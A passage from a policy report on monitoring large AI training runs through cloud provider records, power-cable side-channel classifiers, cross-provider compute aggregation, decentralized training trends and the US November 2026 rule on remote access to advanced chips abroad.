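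A provider that rents out whole servers may still run a layer of its own software beneath the customer's and take readings from there. Rahman and Tajdari assumed this when they considered cloud customers who might try to hide training. On a "bare metal" server, the customer controls all the software. The provider still knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, controls the network and can meter the power, but it can't easily collect readings from inside the chips or be sure that those readings are genuine. Developers who run their own data centers pose the same problem on a larger scale.

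Sensors outside the chip could help a provider identify training runs, since it owns the building and can attach them to the power cables. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models in training and inference and of 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The parameter update at the end of each training step was especially easy to recognize because the chip briefly drew less power.

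They also made 680 recordings of training in four disguises. When tested on each disguise after learning from the other three, the classifier caught at least 99% of the training in three cases and between 48% and 88% in the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power raised the fourth result to at least 98%. All of these tests used a single chip, so nobody knows how well the method would work in a server with eight chips or in a whole building.

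The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. With the same slowdown, the compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost between $195 million and $456 million instead of about $140 million, again at $2 per H100-hour. Disguised training is therefore easier to notice in the billing records than ordinary training, because the developer would have to rent more chips or keep them for longer, and would reach the provider's chip-hour alerts with less of its training done.

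Managed training services make it easier to identify a workload as training. The customer supplies its code and data, and the provider's software starts the servers, runs the job and shuts the servers down. The provider then has a record of the training job request, the start and end times, and the number of machines. A customer could use such a service for other work but would have little reason to, so the record is good evidence of training in ordinary cases.

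#### Confidential computing

Confidential computing runs code in a protected area of the processor called a trusted execution environment. Other software on the machine, including the provider's, cannot read the code or data inside. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, as do data-center processors from AMD and Intel.

With encryption, the provider can still count chip-hours, because its billing records show how many chips the customer rented and for how long. It can also still measure the server's power use and the amount of data passing through its network. Classifying the workload may become harder if the customer's settings block readings from inside the chip, but the provider could still use the power and network data.

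The same technology could even give a monitor more information. The protected area can produce a signed statement about the software it is running, which an outsider can check without seeing the code or data. Heim and colleagues suggest that developers could use such statements to prove that they ran a particular safety test or did not train on a particular dataset. A provider's ordinary records cannot show either. In 2024 several organizations were working on this, but nobody had fully proved it in commercial use, and methods for training runs were less advanced than those for testing finished models.

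These proofs would help most with developers who want to show that they follow the rules. A developer who had skipped the safety test would not offer a proof. To catch that developer, a law would have to require the proof from every developer above a threshold.

### What the provider may look at and report

Providers usually promise not to access customers' data unless the customer agrees, the law requires it or they need to in order to keep the service running. Heim and colleagues would keep these limits, and they reject giving providers direct access to customers' code and data. Their proposals rely on measurements such as power use and network traffic, which many providers already collect.

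Checking on customers for a government is a new use of these readings, though, and the provider's terms would have to explain what data it collects, how long it keeps them and who may use them. The same problem has come up under the US rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that suppliers and operators may need to know more about how customers use their computing capacity, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to this information.

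Privacy law is not a major obstacle to these measurements. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects individuals and places fewer limits on data about companies, and nearly all customers using 1.4 million chip-hours will be companies. Login records and staff names are still personal data, but a provider doesn't need them to count chip-hours or classify a job.

Trade secrets are a bigger concern. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure and even its parameters. A probe that takes 10 million readings a second might therefore reveal information valuable to a developer's rivals. The classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 of the readings, so a monitor could discard most of the detail. Rahman and Tajdari call their one-per-second readings privacy-preserving because they contain no code, data or parameters.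 That seems reasonable, but they did not test what a rival could infer from the readings. A regulator should ask for such a test before requiring providers to store them for years.

Providers could also limit the risk by analyzing the readings themselves and sending the government only the results. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider might report a customer only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The government would then receive very little data about developers who follow the rules, but it would have to trust the provider's judgment, which is awkward when the provider has invested in the customer.

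Foreign customers may be harder to reassure. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. A company in Europe or Asia might reasonably wonder where its usage records would end up. Heim and colleagues propose that American providers could report a customer in an allied country to that country's own government, which would share some information with the US government.

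A provider may also have legal reasons not to examine its customers' jobs too closely. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the November rule, like Commerce's 2024 proposal, treats awareness of a high probability as "knowledge." Under such a test, a provider that runs a classifier could learn facts that oblige it to apply for a license or turn a customer away, while a competitor without a classifier might keep the business. Few providers are likely to run one voluntarily, so a government that wants large jobs classified would probably have to require it of all providers.

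## Adding up computing power bought from several providers

A cloud provider can count the chip-hours a customer uses on its machines, but not those the customer rents elsewhere. The largest developers that rent compute use several suppliers. In 2024 Heim and colleagues already named Amazon and Google as Anthropic's partners. Press reports on Anthropic's 2026 prospectus list six suppliers, none of which accounts for much more than a quarter of their combined commitments.

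Developers have ordinary reasons to buy computing power from several providers. Chips are scarce, so a developer that needs several hundred thousand gets them wherever it can. Having several suppliers also helps it negotiate prices. A developer with only one supplier would be in serious trouble after an outage or a canceled contract.

### A program with four suppliers

Suppose a developer needs 10^26 FLOP over 90 days and buys it in equal parts from four providers. At 40% utilization, each provider supplies about 8,100 H100s and bills for 17.5 million chip-hours, or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the providers set alerts at 50% and 80% of 10^26, as Egan and Heim suggested, none would go off, because each provider would count only 25%. With the EU's threshold of 10^25, each provider would count 2.5 times the threshold. Adding up usage across providers therefore matters most for high thresholds. Like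 a single provider's chip-hours, the total is only an upper limit on the size of any one run.

A developer can also split the work on one model among several providers. After pre-training, developers often improve a reasoning model by having it attempt many problems and then adjusting its parameters toward the better attempts. Different machines can generate these attempts almost independently. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the start-up Prime Intellect generated attempts for its INTELLECT-2 model on more than 800 scattered machines, which used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. The EU's law suggests counting all of this compute, so a developer that pre-trained with one provider and generated attempts with three others would need to add up its compute from all four to know whether it had crossed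 a threshold.

A developer that buys computing power from four providers can add up the total from its bills, but its regulator usually cannot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, without an independent technical way to check them. Adding up the providers' records would be such a check.

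### What the providers would have to agree on

A single provider can easily add up a customer's use. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, by Heim and Egan, points out that a provider bills each customer for use across all its data centers, so it can track and limit the total with its standard billing practices. AWS must already do something like this to enforce its limit of 256 reserved instances per organization.

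Providers would first need a common way to identify customers. The developer in the example might sign two contracts through its American parent company and two through a European subsidiary, perhaps for tax reasons. Adding up the bills by customer name would then show two companies with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each. Company registration or tax numbers would work better than names, and Egan and Heim already propose that providers collect them, but someone would still have to record which companies belong to the same group.

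Providers would also have to count FLOP the same way. If two of the four reported the most their chips could have done in 16-bit arithmetic, and the other two assumed 40% utilization, the first two would each report 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the others 2.5 × 10^25. The total would be 1.7 × 10^26, or 70% too high. The problem gets worse when one provider rents out Nvidia chips and another Google's TPUs. It would be simpler for every provider to report the type of chip, the number of chips, the dates and the hours, and for one office to convert everything to FLOP with one formula.

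Resale can inflate the total too. If a reseller and the provider behind it both attributed the same 17.5 million chip-hours to the developer, the total would be a quarter too high. To avoid this double counting, each company would have to report whose chips the customer used.

### Reports to a regulator

The most direct way to add up the figures is for every provider to report them to a government office. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have produced a total, because it covered only what the National Law Review calls "known instances" of large training runs. A provider that supplies a quarter of a program's computing power may well not know that the program is large.

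Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report only customers they have reason to suspect. This has the same problem, since none of the four providers in the example would have reason to suspect the customer. To add up the shares, a regulator would have to receive figures on customers who look entirely innocent.

Requiring reports at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, would bring in all four reports. It would also bring in many others, because 10^25 FLOP is about what 800 H100s can do in a year, and a company could use that many just to run a chatbot. The regulator would hold a list of who buys how much compute from whom, which would interest competitors, investors and foreign spies. Foreign customers might be especially reluctant to appear on an American list.

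This design should raise few antitrust problems, because each provider deals only with the government and learns nothing about its rivals. That is a large advantage, since the other designs require cooperation between providers that compete for the same few customers.

### A clearing house

A bank clearing house receives payment records from its member banks and works out what each owes the others. A similar body for compute, probably run by the industry, could add up each customer's usage from the providers' figures and notify the regulator only when a total crosses the threshold, so the government would see very few records.

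Heim and colleagues found that cloud providers already exchange some customer information with other companies to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, Commerce's 2024 proposal suggested that providers join a consortium for "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics". However, the consortium was proposed in response to hackers who rent servers, not to add up training compute.

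The main problem is antitrust. If Amazon learned how much capacity a customer rented from Google, it could use that information to set its own prices or decide how hard to pursue the customer. Even an alert without figures would reveal something about rivals' sales. If a provider had supplied 25% of the threshold amount and was told that the customer had reached the threshold, it would know that its rivals had sold the other 75%. A clearing house would therefore have to send its alerts to the regulator and the customer rather than the providers, and its staff could not work for the providers.

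The members' conflicts of interest also complicate the arrangement. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to a developer, as Amazon and Google have to Anthropic, has an unusually strong incentive to collude with the developer on false reports, because both profit from the developer's rapid progress. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme for such partnerships. A clearing house controlled by the largest cloud companies would need both, and smaller providers would also want a say in its rules and fees.

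### Matching without revealing the figures

Cryptography offers a way to add numbers that nobody is willing to disclose. In a technique called secret sharing, each provider splits its figure into two random-looking parts and sends them to two independent servers. Take the four providers in the example, each with a figure of 25 (in units of 10^24 FLOP):

| Provider | Sent to server A | Sent to server B | True figure |
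|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | −36 | 25 |
| 2 | 140 | −115 | 25 |
| 3 | −8 | 33 | 25 |
| 4 | 47 | −22 | 25 |
| Total | 240 | −140 | 100 |

Neither server can work out any provider's figure from the parts it receives, but the two servers' totals add up to 100, or 10^26 FLOP. Further encryption can hide the total and reveal only whether it exceeds the threshold. The providers would also replace each customer's registration number with a code that they all compute in the same way, using a secret key. If the code didn't depend on a secret key, anyone could compute it for every registered company and look up who was on the list.

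This method protects trade secrets best and greatly reduces the antitrust risk, though rivals would still need legal clearance to set up a joint system. But it makes errors hard to find. A single wrong digit in a registration number produces a different code, and employees can't look through the list for entries that are probably the same company. The servers also add up whatever the providers enter, so a regulator would still have to audit the original bills. If the two servers' operators cooperated, they could reconstruct all the data.

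All of these designs are harder to carry out when the providers are in different countries. If one of the four were a European AI gigafactory, its operator would have to keep its operational data inside the EU, so an American office could count at most 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP from the other three.

A government could begin more simply than any of these designs by requiring each developer above a threshold to name all its suppliers, then asking those suppliers how many chip-hours they provided to it. Securities law has already produced such a list for Anthropic. No provider would see a rival's figures, and the regulator would receive records only on the developers covered by the rules. A developer could leave a supplier off its list, so the regulator would still want reports from the largest providers. Even so, this approach would probably be enough to check the companies now at the frontier.

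### One training run at distant sites

A developer that rents chips from four providers usually can't combine them into one cluster, because chips in a training run update each other several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains. In data parallelism, the method most relevant to distant sites, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes different text. After every batch, the groups combine their parameter changes to keep the copies identical.

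An ordinary internet connection is much too slow for training a large model across several providers' computers. Epoch AI calculates that if DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, were trained over a typical home connection, each exchange of data would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

The groups can exchange data much less often if each trains alone for many steps and then combines its accumulated changes with those of the others. Douillard and colleagues showed in 2023 that groups using a method called DiLoCo could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in the model's performance. Developers also compress the changes before sending them.

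Sites that exchange data less often waste some of their compute, because their copies of the model diverge between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a run with one.

A company with its own fiber-optic cables can avoid most of this loss by exchanging data after every batch. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, though neither company has said how far apart its centers were. Nvidia has tested training between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

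Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyzes a much larger 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Processing each batch would take about 4.8 seconds, and exchanging data between sites would take about 0.22 seconds. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centers. In about 100 days, the sites could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as many as the run that produced Grok 4. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can get enough power for them, because a network adds engineering problems, points of failure and permits.

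A training run that one company spreads across linked sites would not be especially hard to monitor, because the company coordinates the whole run and has the records, and even the smallest site in Epoch AI's plan draws 300 megawatts. The US rule of November 2026 also has a test for linked data centers.

### The largest runs over the internet

Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" for one company's training at several sites and "decentralised" for training on compute that a community contributes, without a central coordinator. Of the two, only decentralised projects use ordinary internet connections. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of the largest such projects at between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

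The best-documented recent run is Covenant-72B, by the company Covenant AI. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) call it the largest of its kind in *Covenant-72B*. Anyone could join or leave, and a scoring system on a blockchain rewarded participants for useful work. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Participants trained alone for 30 steps at a time and compressed their changes by a factor of more than 146 before uploading them, which together cut the data each one sent by a factor of more than 4,000.

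Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. About 155 H100s could do the same amount of computation in 90 days. The table compares this run with others. The figures for Consilience, from the start-up Nous Research, cover only its first training run.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
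| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |
| GPT-6 Astra (one company, estimate) | Not published | Not published | Nearly 10^27 |

GPT-6 Astra took roughly 2,000 times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B. Covenant performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2, but it did worse on several tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues point out that Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text, so these results are fairly good evidence for Covenant's training method.

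Orion-100B shows why a monitor should not judge these projects by the number of parameters. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents it as the largest training run over the open internet. It has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but the company Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days, when it had used about 1/700 as much compute as Covenant-72B. It is still an example of combining computing power from different providers, because Macrocosmos rented 48 older A100s in five American data centers from more than one company.

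### Will the gap last?

Training with infrequent communication could weaken thresholds that each provider applies only to its own customers. How soon this matters depends on how fast such training runs grow.

People who build these systems expect the gap to close. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* says there is "no core technical blocker" to training of this kind. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) claims that the projects have overcome every major objection, including cost and scale. It cites a 72-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model that Pluralis trained on thousands of mixed GPUs in June 2026. If the 72-billion-parameter model is Covenant-72B, its training used less than a thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

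Cruz's argument is about cost. Orion trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one data center, and its chips cost as little as $1.25 an hour. Since each chip holds only part of the model, someone with a single GPU could take part, whereas a Covenant participant needs equipment that rents for about $50 an hour. But Orion's chips were A100s, which are much slower than newer chips. At $1.25 an hour, 48 of them for two days cost about $2,900, while the same number of operations on H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilization would cost about $930. A lower hourly price can therefore mean a higher total cost, which supports the call in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), an academic survey, for standard comparisons of complete training costs.

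Epoch AI's evidence for rapid growth is stronger. The compute used in decentralized runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both rates held, decentralized runs would catch up after about five and a half years. Epoch AI also thinks internet speeds will not be the limiting factor, because developers have not yet combined most of the known methods for reducing communication.

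The harder task is to gather enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak, which would yield about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. This is only a rough guide because, as Kryś and colleagues caution, simulating proteins is very different from training a model. The Bitcoin network, whose members earn money for taking part, has equipment worth about $30 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the same sum spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is more than any run so far, but it would take a payment scheme as attractive as Bitcoin's. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects are unlikely to catch up this decade.

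Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead, since they have far more chips and can adopt any method the smaller projects invent. They estimated that start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for a single run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s, with nothing left for staff.

The most recent runs also suggest slower growth than Epoch AI's long-term trend. Between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, training compute rose about eightfold, or roughly fivefold a year. Compute for frontier runs grew at about the same rate, so the gap did not narrow. Two runs are weak evidence, and a single well-funded project could change the trend.

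Decentralized training is much closer to fixed compute thresholds than to the frontier. It would have to grow about 21-fold from Covenant-72B to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would take about one year at Epoch AI's long-term growth rate and about two at the recent rate. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take between two and three and a half years. Covenant-72B already used well over 10^22 FLOP, the strictest monitoring threshold in the proposed international agreements, and about half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the same proposal would ban training.

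## The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad

Since November 19, 2026, US export controls have covered some rentals of computing power in foreign data centers as well as shipments of chips. The aim is to keep Chinese companies from remotely training and running advanced models on American chips, not to track large training runs in general. But a data center that wants more American chips now has to check who owns its customers, and some of the resulting records will reach the US government.

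### How Chinese companies came to rent chips they could not buy

Export law covers goods, software and technology. In January 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues the export controls, advised that a company selling computing capacity over a network exports none of these. BIS repeated the advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

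The advice became important once the United States restricted chip sales. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the bureau's limits from a year earlier. From November 17, 2023, an exporter needed a license to ship advanced AI chips to any country "for an entity" with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The regulations list the 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran, as Country Group D:5. In the rest of this section, "restricted companies" are companies with such headquarters.

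The 2023 rule barred the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company from buying H100s without a license, but most of the industry believed the subsidiary could still rent them from a Singaporean data center. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. Local data centers rented some of these chips to Chinese companies, and smugglers probably moved others to China, but import statistics don't distinguish rented chips from smuggled ones.

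The Biden administration tried to control the whole chip trade with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into tiers, required licenses for chips worldwide and added a control on the parameters of some advanced models. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Replacing the rule took a year and a half. In the meantime, on May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies was still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

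A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS control access to chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and BIS supported it, but WilmerHale reported that it had not become law as of November 18. If this Congress ends in January 2027 without passing the bill, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

### The Megaspeed case

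Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, became the best-known example of how hard it is to track chips through Southeast Asia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), it began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. It took its present name in March 2023, when Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company, received all its shares. By that November, an entity belonging to the Singaporean businessman Tan Yong Pong held Alice Huang's shares, and Megaspeed no longer listed Huang (also known as Huang Le) as a director. Megaspeed's assets then grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*.

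Megaspeed faces allegations that it passed large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies in breach of US controls. The company said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers, and nobody has proved any in court. Singapore opened an investigation in February 2025, partly into possible false declarations about server purchases. The authorities found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed a crime, though they suspected she had understated her role in the company. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

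The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid reports of a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation). US officials have not determined whether she was a Chinese spy, and Beijing rejects the allegation. On the day he resigned, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the new rule could help the department answer its critics.

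For a monitor, Megaspeed's ownership history matters more than the scandal. The company's public filings in 2024 showed a Singaporean shareholder, but Singapore's government has since said that Alice Huang was chief executive and one of the company's key controllers when its investigation began. A check on registered owners could have missed her. Megaspeed has also hired a law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. That should show whether the chips are still in its data centers, but a customer in China can use a chip remotely while it stays in Singapore.

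### The new license requirement

BIS released the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), three days before it took effect. Its central provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. An exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to any data center abroad if the exporter knows that the data center gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". No license exceptions apply, and BIS will decide applications case by case.

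#### What 12 million TPP means

Total processing performance, or TPP, is the export-control measure of a chip's speed. It is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic the speed doubles but the number of bits halves, so the TPP stays the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. The threshold is therefore

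12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 758 H100s

National Law Review calculated the equivalent for other chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

At 40% utilization, 758 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day. They would need about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. They could have done the Covenant-72B training run in under three weeks. The limit is therefore far below frontier scale. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 43 times as many H100s, so a restricted company preparing such a run abroad would exceed the limit long before it had assembled its cluster.

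WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the threshold. BIS guidance from May 2025 had pointed exporters to data centers above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s, roughly the threshold, need only about one megawatt, including cooling. Renting that many costs about $1.1 million a month at $2 per chip-hour. Even a self-service customer can exceed the limit by renting a full AWS block of 512 B300s, which comes to 27.6 million TPP. AWS rents out B300s in South Korea and India.

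The figure is this low partly because BIS wants to stop restricted companies from running advanced models as well as training them, and a cluster of a few hundred chips can serve many users. The low figure also means BIS doesn't have to distinguish training from other work. TPP comes from a chip's specifications, so an operator can work out its total by counting the chips it makes available to restricted companies, without measuring power or utilization.

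#### Linked data centers

An operator must add up the capacity that restricted companies can use across "linked data centers". These are separate sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". If a Chinese customer uses 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand through one such network, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the license requirement applies.

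Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that BIS has not clearly said whether an operator must add together the access it gives to separate restricted companies. Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would use 15.8 million TPP in total, but each would use less than a seventh of the limit. A cautious operator would count their combined use.

#### What an exporter must find out

The license requirement depends on the exporter's "knowledge" of how the data center will use the chips. To show that it lacks this knowledge, the exporter must obtain enough information about the data center's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center will not or cannot provide this information, BIS will presume that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before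 it ships the chips.

This is a clever way to reach companies over which BIS has little direct power. A data center operator in Johor may not care much about a letter from Washington, but it wants its next delivery of Nvidia chips. The pressure is weaker on an operator that has already bought all the chips it wants.

The checks extend beyond the data center's own customers. According to BIS, a data center provides access "for" a restricted company if it rents chips to an unrestricted customer that trains models for that company, helps to train them or provides models to it. If an Indian developer rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and licensed its model to a bank in Shanghai, the data center would, on a plain reading, need to know about the bank. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) finds that the rule appears to require checks on who controls a customer as well as who owns it. Checks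 on control could help in a case like Megaspeed's, but only if the data center looked beyond the company register.

BIS had already made customer checks a condition of some chip sales. In January 2026 President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and a rule in the Federal Register (2026) listed conditions for such exports. The buyer must run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A testing laboratory must also examine every shipment, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. Those checks apply to chips the buyer holds, while the November rule covers chips in other countries that Chinese companies want to use.

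#### Chips already abroad

The license requirement continues after delivery, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, which needs its own license. For example, a Malaysian operator that bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 for European customers would need a license to give a Chinese company access to 900 of them in 2027, even though no chip would move. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they took no part in the original export. Exporters must warn their buyers of the requirement.

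An operator who knows that a server is for a prohibited use needs a license even if a foreign company built the server around the American chips. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not remove this requirement either.

Data centers that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before November 19 have 90 days to get a license to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as February 17, 2027, and says the operator must have the license by then. An operator whose application is still pending must therefore cut off its customer or risk "future export restrictions". BIS did not define a significant volume for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks it probably means the same 12 million TPP.

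#### The exception for recommender systems

A data center needs no license for computing power that restricted companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users, but it must file a report with BIS. The definition of a recommender system excludes any system that generates new content, so a Chinese retailer could not use the same exempt chips to run a chatbot.

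This is the only part of section 744.24 that requires an operator to know what its customer's chips are computing. Companies also train large recommender systems on the same kinds of chips as language models, so detecting training would not show which kind of model a customer is training. The classifiers that can distinguish training from inference were not designed to tell the two kinds of model apart. BIS will probably rely on the customer's word, the contract and the filed report.

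### Five countries with a license requirement of their own

Exporters also need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable and can add other countries to the list. It will judge applications partly by how well a country's own export controls work and how far its officials cooperate with American enforcement. The US government has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

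The allegations against Megaspeed concern chips that may have left their declared destination, so this requirement addresses them more directly than section 744.24 does. A Singaporean cloud company now needs BIS's permission for every shipment, including those meant only for local customers.

Companies with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, do not need this license. Amazon can therefore keep adding chips to its sites in São Paulo and Jakarta, as long as its suppliers send BIS monthly reports. According to National Law Review (2026), each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. If BIS added up these reports, it would have a running count of the new chips that American companies receive in the five countries. Section 744.24 still applies to American companies, so Amazon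 would need a license to rent 800 H100s in Jakarta to a Chinese company.

### What a monitor gains

BIS can now obtain several kinds of information that it had no regular way of getting before:

| Record | Who has it | What it could show about a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks, including ownership | The data center, with enough passed on for the exporter to show BIS | Whether a restricted company is behind a customer |
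| License applications | BIS | Who wants a large amount of capacity, and where |
| Recommender-system reports | BIS | Which arrangements claim the exception |
| Monthly reports for the five countries | BIS | How many chips each American company received, and their peak speed |

The license applications are probably the most valuable of these. If a Chinese developer wanted to rent 32,500 H100s in Malaysia, officials would have to approve the rental first, and they could attach conditions or refuse, as public supercomputer programs can.

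Little of the rule concerns training itself. Nobody has to tell BIS that a run has started, how many operations it will take or what the model can do. The rule has no equivalent of the training reports in Commerce's 2024 proposal. A license file would show how many chips a company may use, but BIS would need the data center's usage records to learn what the company did with them.

Most large developers also fall outside the rule. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI can rent as many chips as they like, at home or abroad, and section 744.24 requires no report about them. The same is true of developers in Europe, India and Japan, unless they work for a restricted company or supply one with models. The rule therefore provides some detail about one group of customers and very little information about the rest.

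The rule also does not cover chips in American data centers. National Law Review explains that these chips have not been exported, so section 744.24 does not apply to them. As far as this rule goes, a Chinese company could rent a cluster in Texas that it would need a license to use in Malaysia. That fits poorly with the rule's aim of controlling Chinese access to American computing power, but it may matter less for monitoring, because a data center in Texas is under American jurisdiction.

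### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The law firm WilmerHale is less sure that the law allows all of it. BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives it power over exports, but it had long held that renting out computing capacity was not an export. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act looks like an admission that it needed new powers from Congress. If Congress fails to pass the bill, a company challenging the rule could cite that failure too.

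The rule is easier to defend when a company ships chips to Malaysia, which is plainly an export, and governments often attach conditions on how a buyer may use controlled goods. It is harder to defend when an operator with chips already in its building signs a new customer, because BIS has to call that a transfer even though the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner. The 90-day deadline for existing services may be the weakest part. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition from which these licenses would provide relief.

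The scope of the 2023 control on exports "for an entity" is also in dispute. BIS now states that the control always covered deliveries to restricted companies as well as cases where such a company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, with more than 50% of its computing power. BIS says exporters who read the 2023 rule more narrowly should report themselves.

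The old control, as BIS now reads it, and the new one cover different cases. The table assumes one Chinese customer renting H100s:

| Chips in the data center | Chips the customer uses | Share | TPP | 2023 control, as BIS reads it | New section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
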